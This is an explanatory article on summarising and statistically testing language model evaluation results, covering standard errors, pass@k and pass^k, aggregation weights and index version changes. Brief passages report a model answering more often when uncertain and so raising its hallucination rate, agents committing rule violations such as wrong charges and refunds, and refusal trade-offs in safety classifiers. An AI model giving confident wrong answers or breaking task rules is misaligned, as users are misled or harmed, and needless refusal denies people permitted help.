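# How to summarise, break down and statistically test the results of language model evaluations

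## Items, trials, scores and the number that summarises them

A language model evaluation is a test in which someone gives a model a set of questions or tasks, scores its responses and reports how well it did. Researchers use evaluations to compare models, companies use them when choosing a product, and government institutes use them to judge, for example, how much a model could help with a cyberattack. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Most people see a benchmark only as a chart with one percentage per model, but each percentage is a summary of a much longer table of individual scores. The statistics of evaluation covers how to reduce that table to a few numbers and how much we can conclude from them.

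Pollsters and medical researchers have relied on this mathematics for decades, but evaluators of language models came to it late. Miller (2024) wrote in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the field had largely ignored what other sciences know about planning and analysing experiments, and that evaluators usually printed the highest score in bold without necessarily checking whether the lead could be luck. In early 2026, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called for comments on a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it still described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

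### From answers to a table of scores

Evaluators usually test a model with particular settings and a particular prompt, sometimes with tools such as web search, and changing any of these can change the score. The word *system* refers to the model together with all of these. An *item* is one question or task in the benchmark, and a *trial* is one attempt by one system at one item. In each trial, the evaluation software sends the item to the system, records the response and passes it to a scorer, which may be an answer key, a program that runs tests, or a second language model acting as judge. Each trial adds one row to a table, giving the system, item, trial and score. The full table is called the *item-level results*, and every summary is calculated from it.

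*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a software package for analysing evaluations. The package handles three kinds of score: right-or-wrong scores (1 or 0), continuous scores between fixed limits, and ratings on a short scale, such as a grade from 1 to 5.

Evaluators have reason to run more than one trial per item because a language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same system can solve an item in one trial and fail it in the next. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness is used, but *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that setting it to zero does not remove all of the variation. Another cause is the way a provider's computers group incoming requests. The network, which brings together public bodies from nine countries and the European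 Union, advises evaluators to run several trials per item where the budget allows. It also tells them to keep the full logs of inputs and outputs, together with the model version, the provider and the settings, because an average alone is not enough for re-examining the results later. Many evaluators do neither. According to *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the machine learning conference ICLR, they often treat these systems as if the same input always produced the same output.

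The headline percentage is usually a plain average of the item scores, where each item's score is the average of its trials. If every item has the same number of trials, this equals the total number of correct answers divided by the total number of trials. If the numbers differ, pooling all the trials would give an item with ten trials ten times the weight of an item with one. Other ways of turning several trials into one item score, such as giving credit if any trial succeeds, measure something different.

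### An invented data set

The calculations that follow use one small, invented data set. Two systems, A and B, each answer the same 200 items once. The items are separate questions in four languages, and every answer is either right or wrong.

| Language | Items | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Neither right | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 120 | 93 | 3 | 15 | 9 | 96 (80%) | 108 (90%) |
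| Spanish | 50 | 34 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 36 (72%) | 41 (82%) |
| Swahili | 20 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 13 (65%) | 10 (50%) |
| Yoruba | 10 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 (50%) | 3 (30%) |
| All | 200 | 138 | 12 | 24 | 26 | 150 (75%) | 162 (81%) |

*Invented data: items by language and by which system answered correctly.*

A bar chart of the overall scores, 75% for A and 81% for B, would leave out much of what the table shows. The two systems got the same result on 164 of the 200 items, so the whole gap of six percentage points comes from the other 36, where B won 24 and A won 12. B leads only in English and Spanish, which supply 170 of the 200 items. A is ahead in Swahili and Yoruba, though on too few items to conclude much yet.

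### The statistical vocabulary

Suppose someone wrote 200 fresh items of the same kind and ran system A again. It would probably not score exactly 75%. A third set would give yet another figure. The *standard error* is the standard deviation of those imagined scores, roughly the typical distance between one run's score and the average over all runs. Nobody has to do the repetitions, because the spread within a single run is enough to estimate it. For right-or-wrong scores with one trial per item, Miller gives the textbook formula

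SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of items. For A in the invented data, that is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) = 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. The square root is bad news for anyone with a small budget, since halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

A *confidence interval* turns the standard error into a range. The common 95% version runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. For A, that is 69% to 81%. If evaluators made many intervals this way, about 95% of them would contain the true value. People often misread the 95% as the probability that one particular interval contains the true value, but any one interval either contains it or doesn't.

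When two systems are compared, the *p-value* is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no true difference between them. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which one system gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. The number of correct answers on such a test has a standard deviation of 5, so chance will often produce a gap of more than two. To get a p-value, an analyst first divides the gap by its standard error, which gives a *z-score*. A z-score of 1 corresponds to a p-value of 0.32, which is very weak evidence of a difference. At 1.96 the p-value is 0.05, the conventional threshold for calling a difference statistically significant, and at 5 it is below one in a million.

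A p-value measures neither the size of the difference between systems nor the probability that they are equal. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* puts intervals first partly because p-values are easy to misinterpret, and supports p-values mainly because journals and reviewers may expect them.

*Power* is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size. In a worked example, Miller calculates that, under his assumptions, an evaluation needs about 969 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of three points, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap. With only 200 items and the same assumptions, the chance of detecting that gap falls to about one in four. So a small evaluation that shows no significant difference may have had little chance of detecting one.

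A *cluster* is a set of items that share a source. Some reading tests have many questions about one passage, and a system that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Ten questions on one passage therefore carry less information than ten questions on ten passages. An analyst who ignores this will report a standard error that is too small. On DROP, a reading benchmark, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated without accounting for clusters.

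### One percentage, two questions

The definition of the standard error relies on imagined repetitions of the evaluation, which could give the system either the same 200 items again or 200 new ones. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), names what each kind of repetition measures. *Benchmark accuracy* is a system's expected score on exactly the items in the benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is its expected score on the wider population of items that the benchmark's items represent.

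For system A, the best estimate for both questions is 75%. The uncertainty differs because only the second question involves luck in the choice of items. How much it differs depends on how consistent A is when given the same item twice, which cannot be determined from the invented data. The following three possibilities are all compatible with a score of 75%.

| How A behaves | Benchmark accuracy, 1 trial per item | Generalized accuracy, 1 trial | Benchmark accuracy, 10 trials | Generalized accuracy, 10 trials |
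|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 150 items, always fails the other 50 | 0 | 3.1 | 0 | 3.1 |
| Always solves 100 items, has an even chance on the other 100 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Has a 75% chance on every item | 3.1 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

*Standard errors in percentage points for three invented versions of system A, with 200 items.*

In the top row, A is perfectly predictable. Running the benchmark again will give 75% again, so there is no uncertainty about benchmark accuracy. Generalized accuracy is still quite uncertain, because another 200 items might have contained more of the kind that A fails, and extra trials don't reduce that uncertainty. In the bottom row, all the items are equally hard for A, so the only randomness is in its answers, and running ten trials per item cuts the standard error to about a third for both kinds of accuracy.

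The arithmetic behind the table is a standard result called the law of total variance. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variance of a single score splits into two parts that add up:

total variance = variance between items + average variance within items

The variance between items, which Wang calls data noise, reflects how much A's chance of success differs from one item to the next. The variance within items, which Wang calls prediction noise, reflects A's inconsistency on a given item. Only prediction noise matters for benchmark accuracy, while both matter for generalized accuracy. Running K trials per item divides the variance within items by K and doesn't change the variance between items.

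One trial per item is not enough to separate the two parts. The formula from the previous subsection still works for generalized accuracy, which is why every entry in that column is 3.1, but it usually overestimates the standard error for benchmark accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, the institute's short account of the publication, shows this on real results, where the simple method made the intervals for benchmark accuracy much too wide. It also notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

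Sources differ on which of the two an evaluator should report. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to Miller's paper, argues that what matters is the average over a whole "question universe", of which the benchmark is a sample. Wang mostly agrees, but allows an exception when the particular questions are what matter, as with a driving theory test whose questions are public or a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. He calls the confidence intervals published with Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, incorrect because they reflect only prediction noise. NIST lets evaluators choose, but they must state their choice. By that standard, intervals like Terminal-Bench's could be valid for benchmark accuracy, but they are wrong when used to argue that one system is better at command-line work in general. Most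 readers want to know which system is better in general, so Wang's complaint is persuasive.

The calculation for generalized accuracy assumes that the items are a random draw from a wider population, which Miller acknowledges is hypothetical and unobserved. If a benchmark's developers picked whatever questions were easy to get, the confidence interval still accounts for random variation in the draw, but not for bias from how the questions were chosen. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) adds prompt wording to items and trials as a source of variance. An evaluator who used a single prompt cannot estimate this variance.

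### How often benchmark papers report uncertainty

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews benchmark practice. It mainly examines construct validity, meaning whether a benchmark measures the ability it claims to measure, but it also records the statistics that benchmark papers use. The review started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small language model, then screened titles and abstracts to reduce them to 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

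Of the 445 papers, 16.0% (about 71) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This count is generous, since a paper could qualify with an uncertainty estimate and no test. The other 84% gave readers comparisons such as "75% against 81%" with nothing to help them judge whether the six-point difference was more than chance.

Generalized accuracy assumes that items are drawn at random, but the review also found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their items, and 12.3% took all their items from readily accessible data sets.

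These figures are approximate because one reviewer coded most of the papers alone. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 papers, they agreed on 68% of the answers on average but on only 38% for the question about sampling, so the sampling percentages are especially rough. The published agreement figures omit the question about statistics. Still, coding errors would have to be very large to turn 16% into a majority. The review's limited coverage is a more serious problem. Bean and colleagues left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and the articles they reviewed stop in 2024, the year Miller's paper appeared, so the review cannot show whether his advice has changed practice.

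## Choosing summary metrics for one benchmark and for several

In the invented data, system A's score of 75% means that it gets three items in four right with one attempt at each. Other claims need different metrics. An airline that lets a system issue refunds unattended needs to know how often it handles the same request correctly on every attempt. A security team that wonders whether a system could ever break into a certain server needs to know whether at least one of many attempts succeeds. Item-level results with several trials per item can supply both figures, and for the same system the second can be more than three times the first. Evaluators therefore need to decide what they want to claim before they pick a metric. Some report a time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time, instead of a percentage.

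### Which answers count as right

Accuracy, the share of items answered correctly, includes some luck when the items are multiple choice. The usual correction for guessing is

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

where chance is the score that random guessing would earn. If the 200 invented items had four options each, chance would be 25%, A's 75% would become 66.7% and B's 81% would become 74.7%. Zero now means no better than guessing. The formula assumes that a system either knows the answer or picks at random from all the options. A system that can rule out two of the four will guess right half the time, and the formula counts the extra luck as knowledge.

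On a single benchmark where every system answers every item, the correction for guessing never changes the ranking. It increases A's standard error from 3.1 to 4.1 points and the gap between A and B by the same proportion, so it adds no evidence that the two systems differ. The correction matters when an analyst averages a four-option test with a ten-option test, because random guessing is expected to score 25% on the first and 10% on the second.

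Designers of benchmarks with longer tasks must decide whether to give partial credit. AutomationBench-AA is a set of 657 office workflows that run across simulated business applications. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models and publishes rankings, scores it in two ways. The main score for a task is the share of its objectives that the system completed, or zero if the system broke any of the task's prohibitions. The second score is the share of workflows in which the system completed every objective without a violation. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI system, scored 68.5% on the first measure and 41.6% on the second. The first is useful to an office where someone will check and finish the work; otherwise, the second is more useful.

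All-or-nothing scoring can produce low scores on tasks with many parts, even when a system gets most of the parts right. GDP.pdf, a test of reading long professional documents, has 100 tasks and 1,275 marking criteria, and a task earns credit only if the answer meets all of its criteria. If a task has thirteen criteria and a system meets each with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it will pass the task about 25% of the time. GPT-6 Astra led this test in September 2026 with 33.2%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), but its answers may still have met most of the criteria.

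The score also depends on how the evaluator treats trials that produce no usable answer. Suppose 20 of A's 50 wrong answers were refusals. A stays at 75% if the evaluator counts them as failures, but if the evaluator leaves them out, A has 150 right out of 180, or 83%, and overtakes B. Few charts show which rule the evaluator used.

A sensible default is to count as a failure anything that a user would experience as one, including a refusal, an answer in an unreadable format or a task that runs out of time, and to publish the number of each. If the evaluator's own equipment crashes, the evaluator should rerun the trial, because the crash isn't evidence about the system. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* roughly follows this division. The company retries a failed request up to 30 times, reviews by hand whatever still fails, and withholds results affected by persistent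 failures. If every provider of a proprietary system blocks a question, the system may lose the marks, though the company considers the effect immaterial.

Time limits and answer formats need the same care. Until September 2026, Artificial Analysis set a 60-second limit on running the programs that systems wrote for SciCode, a scientific programming test. It then raised the limit to 300 seconds and regraded the results, because it had been failing code that was slow but correct. For multiple-choice tests, its software looks for an answer in the requested format and, if it finds none, tries eight looser patterns. Without these looser patterns, a knowledge test partly measures how well a system follows formatting instructions.

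Plain accuracy also gives a system no reason to admit ignorance, since a wrong answer and "I don't know" score the same. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, therefore reports a hallucination rate alongside accuracy. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on this test than its predecessor, but also answered more often when uncertain, which raised its hallucination rate by 14 points to 50%.

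### At least one success, or success every time

Evaluators who run several trials per item can report more than average accuracy. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed.

Suppose a system has tried an item n times and succeeded c times. To estimate both quantities, imagine picking k of the n recorded trials at random, without picking any trial twice. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are C(n, k) possible picks, of which C(c, k) contain only successes and C(n − c, k) contain only failures. So

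pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If a system succeeds in 7 of 10 trials and k = 3, there are 120 ways to choose three trials, of which 35 contain only successes and one contains only failures. The same ten trials therefore give a pass^3 of 35/120, or 29.2%, and a pass@3 of 119/120, or 99.2%.

The counting formulas are unbiased because any three different trials are three separate attempts. Treating 70% as the true success rate and cubing it gives 34.3% for pass^3, but this method is biased upwards. The 70% is itself an estimate, and the cubes of estimates that scatter around a true value average more than the cube of that value. The corresponding method for pass@3, which gives 97.3% here, is biased downwards for the same reason. The counting formulas require n to be at least k, and preferably much larger, because with n = k each item's pass^k estimate can only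 be 0 or 1.

For a whole benchmark, the evaluator calculates the figure for each item and averages over items. Overall accuracy does not determine this average. The three invented versions of system A all score 75% but have very different averages.

| How A behaves | Accuracy | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 150 items, always fails the other 50 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Always solves 100 items, has an even chance on the other 100 | 75% | 93.8% | 56.3% |
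| Has a 75% chance on every item | 75% | 98.4% | 42.2% |

*True values for three invented versions of system A, with 200 items.*

pass@k suits claims about a capability ceiling, meaning what a system can do at all. It also suits practical work where something reliable picks out the success, as when a programmer runs ten candidate programs through a good set of tests. An attacker who is free to keep trying is in a similar position. Where nobody can tell the good attempt from the bad ones, a high pass@k is of little use to the person with the task. The metric also becomes meaningless when guessing works. On a four-option question, a random guesser has a pass@10 of 94%.

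pass^k is the better choice for dependable use without supervision, such as customer service, where the hundredth customer deserves the same treatment as the first. Most published scores are neither. In its methodology, Artificial Analysis generally reports pass@1, which with repeated trials is simply average accuracy. One exception is AA-AnalystAgent, a set of 80 data-analysis tasks that each system attempts five times and for which the company reports pass^5.

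### The Princeton study of agent reliability

pass^k combines how capable a system is with how steady it is. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure steadiness separately. Their subject is agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as searching the web or changing a booking. Borrowing from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people, the Princeton team divided reliability into four dimensions and defined twelve metrics. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

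| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate across repeated runs of the task |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often the agent takes each type of action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of edits needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into another's |
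| Consistency | Resources | Falls towards 0 as cost, time and number of calls vary more between runs |
| Robustness | Faults, environment, prompt wording (three metrics) | Accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success |
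| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a violation of the rules |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the violations, counting only tasks that had one |

In the paper's example of the outcome metric, an agent that approves the same refund request in three runs out of five has p = 0.6 and scores 0.04. An agent that always approves it scores 1, and so does one that always refuses it, because the metric measures repeatability, not correctness.

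The team tested agents on 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing and files, and 26 from τ-bench, a simulated airline help desk. It left out the other 24 of τ-bench's original 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. Each agent ran every task five times under identical conditions, with temperature at zero where the provider allowed it. The team then reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random 20% of the time. It also asked the agents how confident they were, and used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to search the records for rule violations. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), sent in March, describes 14 systems and over 500 benchmark runs. The later conference paper covers 15 systems and corrects a mistake in how an earlier version calculated outcome consistency.

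Their main finding is that reliability improved much less than accuracy over about two years of releases. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low throughout, and smaller systems were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Most handled tool failures well, but rephrasing the request made several perform noticeably worse. Calibration improved in recent systems, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, so a recent system's confidence may match its overall success rate without indicating which answers are likely to be wrong. Rule violations also became rarer, and wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind.

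Outcome consistency depends partly on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues present their metrics as independent of it. A system with 90% accuracy cannot score below 0.64, because few of its tasks can have a success rate near half, while a system with 50% accuracy can score close to zero. Once a system succeeds more than half the time, further gains in accuracy should raise consistency almost automatically, which makes the small improvement in consistency more striking. The formula also slightly overstates the consistency of erratic agents. With only five runs per task, an agent that succeeds at random half the time averages 0.2 instead of zero.

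The paper's overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. It leaves out safety because an average would hide catastrophic behaviour in 1% of cases if the agent behaved well in the other 99%. That is a good reason, and it applies to most composite scores. The paper's broad finding that accuracy gains don't guarantee similar gains in reliability seems solid for the tasks tested. The exact size of the gap could easily change with other tasks, since the evidence comes from only two benchmarks, one of them tiny, and a single set of supporting software for each.

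### Two error rates for refusals and safety classifiers

A safety classifier flags harmful requests or responses so that a system can block them. Its *false negative rate* is the share of harmful ones it misses, and its *false positive rate* is the share of harmless ones it flags. A system that refuses requests itself, without a separate classifier, can make the same two mistakes.

A system can bring its rate of helping with harmful requests to zero by refusing everything, or its rate of refusing harmless requests to zero by refusing nothing. Most classifiers produce a score and flag anything above a threshold, so a developer can lower one rate and raise the other by moving the threshold. Evaluators should report both rates at the threshold that will be used.

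Overall accuracy isn't enough to judge a classifier, because it depends on the mix of requests. A classifier that catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones has an accuracy of 92.5% on a test that is half harmful and half harmless. In 100,000 real requests of which 100 are harmful, it would catch 90 of those but also flag 4,995 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be genuine. A classifier that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 99.9% on the same traffic. Readers can work all of this out from both error rates and an estimate of how common harmful requests are, but not from accuracy alone.

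In December 2026 Artificial Analysis announced a Safety Index that measures how well systems balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. Covering both is better than listing only refusal rates, but a single number can't show how a system balances the two. If an index averaged the two success rates, a system that refused 98% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would score 89. A system that refused 80% and answered 98% would get the same score, even though the two would suit different organisations, such as a hospital and a weapons laboratory.

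### Combining several tasks into one number

Most comparisons cover several benchmarks, or several parts of one, so the evaluator has to decide how much weight to give each. The invented data show how much can depend on this decision. Here the four languages serve as the tasks.

| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Item-weighted mean | 75.0 | 81.0 |
| Equal weight per language | 66.75 | 63.0 |
| Weights from expected use (40% English, 30% Spanish, 20% Swahili, 10% Yoruba) | 71.6 | 73.6 |
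| Mean win rate, A against B | 50 | 50 |
| Interquartile mean | 68.5 | 66.0 |
| Worst language | 50 | 30 |

*Invented data: six summaries of the same results, in percent.*

The item-weighted mean counts all 200 items equally, so English, with 120 of them, dominates and B scores higher. Weighting each language equally makes one Yoruba item count as much as twelve English items, and A scores higher. Neither weighting is the natural choice, because the number of items in a task often reflects only how many questions the developers could find, and equal weights change whenever someone splits a task in two.

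For anyone with a particular purpose, weights based on expected use are the most defensible. B leads by 10 points in English and Spanish and trails by 15 in Swahili and 20 in Yoruba. If a company's users write Swahili and Yoruba equally often, B is the better choice as long as those two languages make up less than about 36% of use. Reporting that break-even point is often more helpful than defending one set of weights. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* describes six Artificial Analysis indices, for fields such as law and healthcare, that weight each benchmark by how often the relevant skill occurs in that field's work. Claude Fable 5 led all six, but the order below it varied considerably by field.

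The *mean win rate* is the share of other systems that a system beats on each task, averaged over tasks. It avoids adding scores on different scales, but each system's result depends on which other systems are compared. When only A and B are compared, each wins two of the four languages, so they tie. Adding a system C that scores 85, 77, 40 and 20 in the four languages puts B ahead of A by 75% to 50%, even though A's and B's scores stay the same. If C scores 70, 60, 55 and 40 instead, A leads B by the same margin.

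The win rate also ignores the size of each win, as do other methods that use only ranks. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found an example in VTAB, a benchmark of 19 image-recognition tasks. Among the six systems with the highest average accuracy, one called Rotation came last on that measure, more than seven points behind the leader, but third by average rank, because it did well on several tasks and very badly on others.

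The *interquartile mean* drops the top and bottom quarters of a system's task scores and averages the rest. This keeps one unusual task from deciding the result, but it also removes B's 30% in Yoruba, which may be the most important number in the table to a Yoruba speaker. A worst-task score reports only the lowest task score, so it suits claims that a system is adequate on every task. It is noisy, though, because it depends on one task, which for B has only ten items. It is also biased downwards, because the lowest of several uncertain scores is likely to be one that chance has pushed below its true value.

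Analysts who average scores on different scales must first convert them to a common scale, and the conversion acts as a hidden weight. One test in the Artificial Analysis index produces an Elo rating, a number that rises as a system wins head-to-head comparisons. The index converts this rating by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A 100-point Elo advantage therefore adds 5 points out of 100 to the converted score and 0.75 points to the index, where the test has a 15% weight. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double the effect of every Elo point without changing the published weights.

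On VTAB, rescaling the scores changed which system came first. Longjohn and colleagues rescaled each task's scores so that the lowest in their simulations became 0 and the highest became 1. Sup-Rotation had led Sup-Exemplar on average accuracy, 68.0 to 67.6, but after rescaling, Sup-Exemplar led 89.5 to 88.4.

### Carrying uncertainty into an aggregate

An average of uncertain scores is itself uncertain. If the errors in the task scores are independent and task j has weight wⱼ, the variance of the combined score is

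variance = Σ wⱼ² × (variance of the score on task j)

and the standard error is its square root. If errors on different tasks tend to go in the same direction, the true variance is larger. For the invented data with equal weight per language, the formula gives a standard error of 5.1 points for A and 4.8 for B. With item weights the figures were 3.1 and 2.8. The ten Yoruba questions, which are 5% of the items, account for 60% of the variance in A's equal-weighted score. A's lead of 3.75 points under that rule is smaller than either standard error, so the change of winner is real as arithmetic but weak as evidence that A is better.

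Longjohn and colleagues describe two more general methods. The *bootstrap* simulates repeating the evaluation. It draws a new set of items for each task from the original ones, allowing repeats, and calculates the aggregate as the benchmark does. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the aggregates forms a confidence interval. The method works for almost any aggregation rule, including ranks and rescaled scores, where no simple formula for the interval exists.

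Longjohn and colleagues' other method is a Bayesian hierarchical model. It treats a system's true accuracies on the various tasks as draws from a common distribution, so results on the other tasks inform the estimate for a task with few items. It requires *priors*, which are assumptions about likely values made before seeing the data. On VTAB, with very weak priors, it gave nearly the same averages as the bootstrap. Neither method could separate the two leading systems. The bootstrap interval for Sup-Rotation's lead in accuracy ran from −0.1 to 0.8 points. The researchers had to simulate individual answers from published accuracies because they had no access to the item-level results.

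The paper also offers a small simulation in favour of the Bayesian method, but it is less convincing than it looks. In the simulation, system B is truly better than system A by 2.5 points on a task with 200 items and equal to it on two much larger tasks. The bootstrap interval for A's average minus B's runs from −5.9 to 1.0 points. The paper says it is wrong to conclude from this that there is no difference, but the interval is only inconclusive and does not support that conclusion. The Bayesian interval runs from −2.1 to −0.3, which correctly favours B. However, the priors already put A at 50% and B at 52.5%, with the weight of about 4,000 imaginary answers against 200 real ones on the small task, so most of the correct conclusion came from the priors.

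Readers often compare two systems by checking whether their 95% intervals overlap. Longjohn and colleagues warn that these intervals can overlap even when the difference between the systems is statistically significant. They therefore draw narrower 83.4% intervals, where a lack of overlap roughly corresponds to significance at the usual 5% level, but they recommend calculating an interval for the difference itself.

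The paper addresses disagreement about weights by showing which system wins under each possible set. VTAB's tasks fall into three categories, so each set of weights can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The researchers coloured each point by the winning system and left it grey where the top two were too close to call. Rotation, which ranked last of the six systems on average accuracy, won in the corner where tasks about structured images have the most weight.

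### Missing scores

Aggregate scores are comparable only if they cover the same tasks, and often some systems don't have a score on every task. Suppose nobody had tested B in Yoruba. Averaging its remaining scores would raise its equal-weighted score from 63.0 to 74.0, because its worst language would be left out. A, with all four languages, would still have 66.75. The fair comparison uses only the three languages they share, where B averages 74.0 and A averages 72.3.

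When few scores are missing, the safest fix is to compare systems only on the tasks they share. When many are missing, hardly any shared tasks may remain, and analysts can instead fit a statistical model to the available scores, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. Counting a missing score as zero is right only if the system attempted the task and failed. Raschka (2026), who adds Artificial Analysis scores to an online gallery of language model designs, lists a category as not available if any of its inputs is missing, but keeps a reported zero as zero. This leaves many blanks. On 2 November 2026, a few days after a new version of the Artificial Analysis index came out, only 15 of his 110 entries had a total under that version.

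Scores are rarely missing at random. A company that chooses which benchmark results to publish will tend to omit those where its system did badly, so an average of published scores is likely to be too high.

### When an index changes version

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index appears widely in news about new systems, and its definition changed in 2026. The current version, 5.0.1, is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The evaluations differ greatly in size, so the weight of a single item also varies. One of the 40 physics problems in CritPt counts as much as 50 of the 3,000 questions in AA-Omniscience.

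Small tests with large weights also make the index less precise than its size suggests. The four coding and science evaluations have between 40 and 132 tasks each and together make up half the index. If repeated runs added no information and scores were near 50%, those four alone would give the index a standard error of about 1.5 points for generalized accuracy. The true figure may be lower, and comparing systems on the same items adds precision, but a one-point lead is still weak evidence that one system is better.

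Claude Opus 5 scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026. In August the company changed the models that grade some answers and updated one of the tests, and Artificial Analysis (2026) then listed the same system at 63. By version 4.3, in September, its score was 51. The top score had also fallen in January, from 73 to 50, when version 4.0 replaced three older tests, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. Plotting these headline scores over time would wrongly suggest that AI had got much worse.

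The drop in September came from harder tests. The company removed GPQA Diamond, a science test that no longer separated the best systems, and added more demanding tasks. On one component, Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 5 scored 89% on version 2.1 and 49.0% on version 4.0. Terminal-Bench has a weight of 10%, so that change alone lowers the model's index score by four points. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 89% on the old version but only 39.9% on the new one, which revealed a gap between the two models. Replacing tests that have become too easy is good practice, but it means a score can only be interpreted with its version number.

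A new version of an index can also change the gap between groups of systems. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a Chinese news report on the October release of version 5, gives the gap between the leading system and the best open-weight one (a system whose files anyone can download) as 3 points under version 4.3 and 12 under version 5. The report attributes the increase to private questions, which systems cannot have practised on and whose weight rose to 60%. That is plausible, but version 5 also gave more weight to long practical tasks, and the total scores don't show how much each change contributed. The 12-point figure also counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although its developer had not yet released it for download, and the gap was 26 points without it.

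An analyst comparing systems from different periods needs scores for all of them from the same version. Artificial Analysis regrades systems when it revises a test, and alongside version 5 it launched a separate Progress Index that puts systems released since November 2022 on one scale. Raschka records the version and date with every score he copies, and shows old and new totals side by side instead of joining them into one series.

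## Putting an interval around a single score

Replacing the tests in an index can move a system's score by ten points, and so can chance on a small benchmark. For system A in the invented data, the simple formula gives a standard error of 3.06 points and a 95% interval from 69.0% to 81.0%. The formula works well enough for A, but it is unreliable when a benchmark has few items or a system gets almost everything right. It also needs adjusting when items have several trials each or share a source.

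### Five ways to calculate the interval

Statisticians call the usual range of 1.96 standard errors either side of the score the *normal interval*, because it assumes that the score would follow the bell-shaped normal distribution over repeated evaluations. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores does so closely, whatever the individual scores look like, but the average of only a few may not. The formula also uses the observed score p in place of the true accuracy, so a lucky run close to 100% gets an interval that is too narrow as well as too high.

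The *Wilson interval* fixes the second problem. It contains every accuracy θ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, using the standard error that θ itself would produce. Solving that condition for θ gives

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z = 1.96. For A the middle of the interval is 74.5%, about what A would have scored with two extra right answers and two extra wrong ones. The limits never fall below 0% or rise above 100%.

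The *exact binomial interval*, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses the exact probability of each possible number of right answers. Its lower limit is the accuracy at which A would have a 2.5% chance of getting 150 or more items right, and its upper limit is the accuracy at which A would have a 2.5% chance of getting 150 or fewer right. The interval covers the true value at least 95% of the time at any sample size, but it is usually wider than it needs to be.

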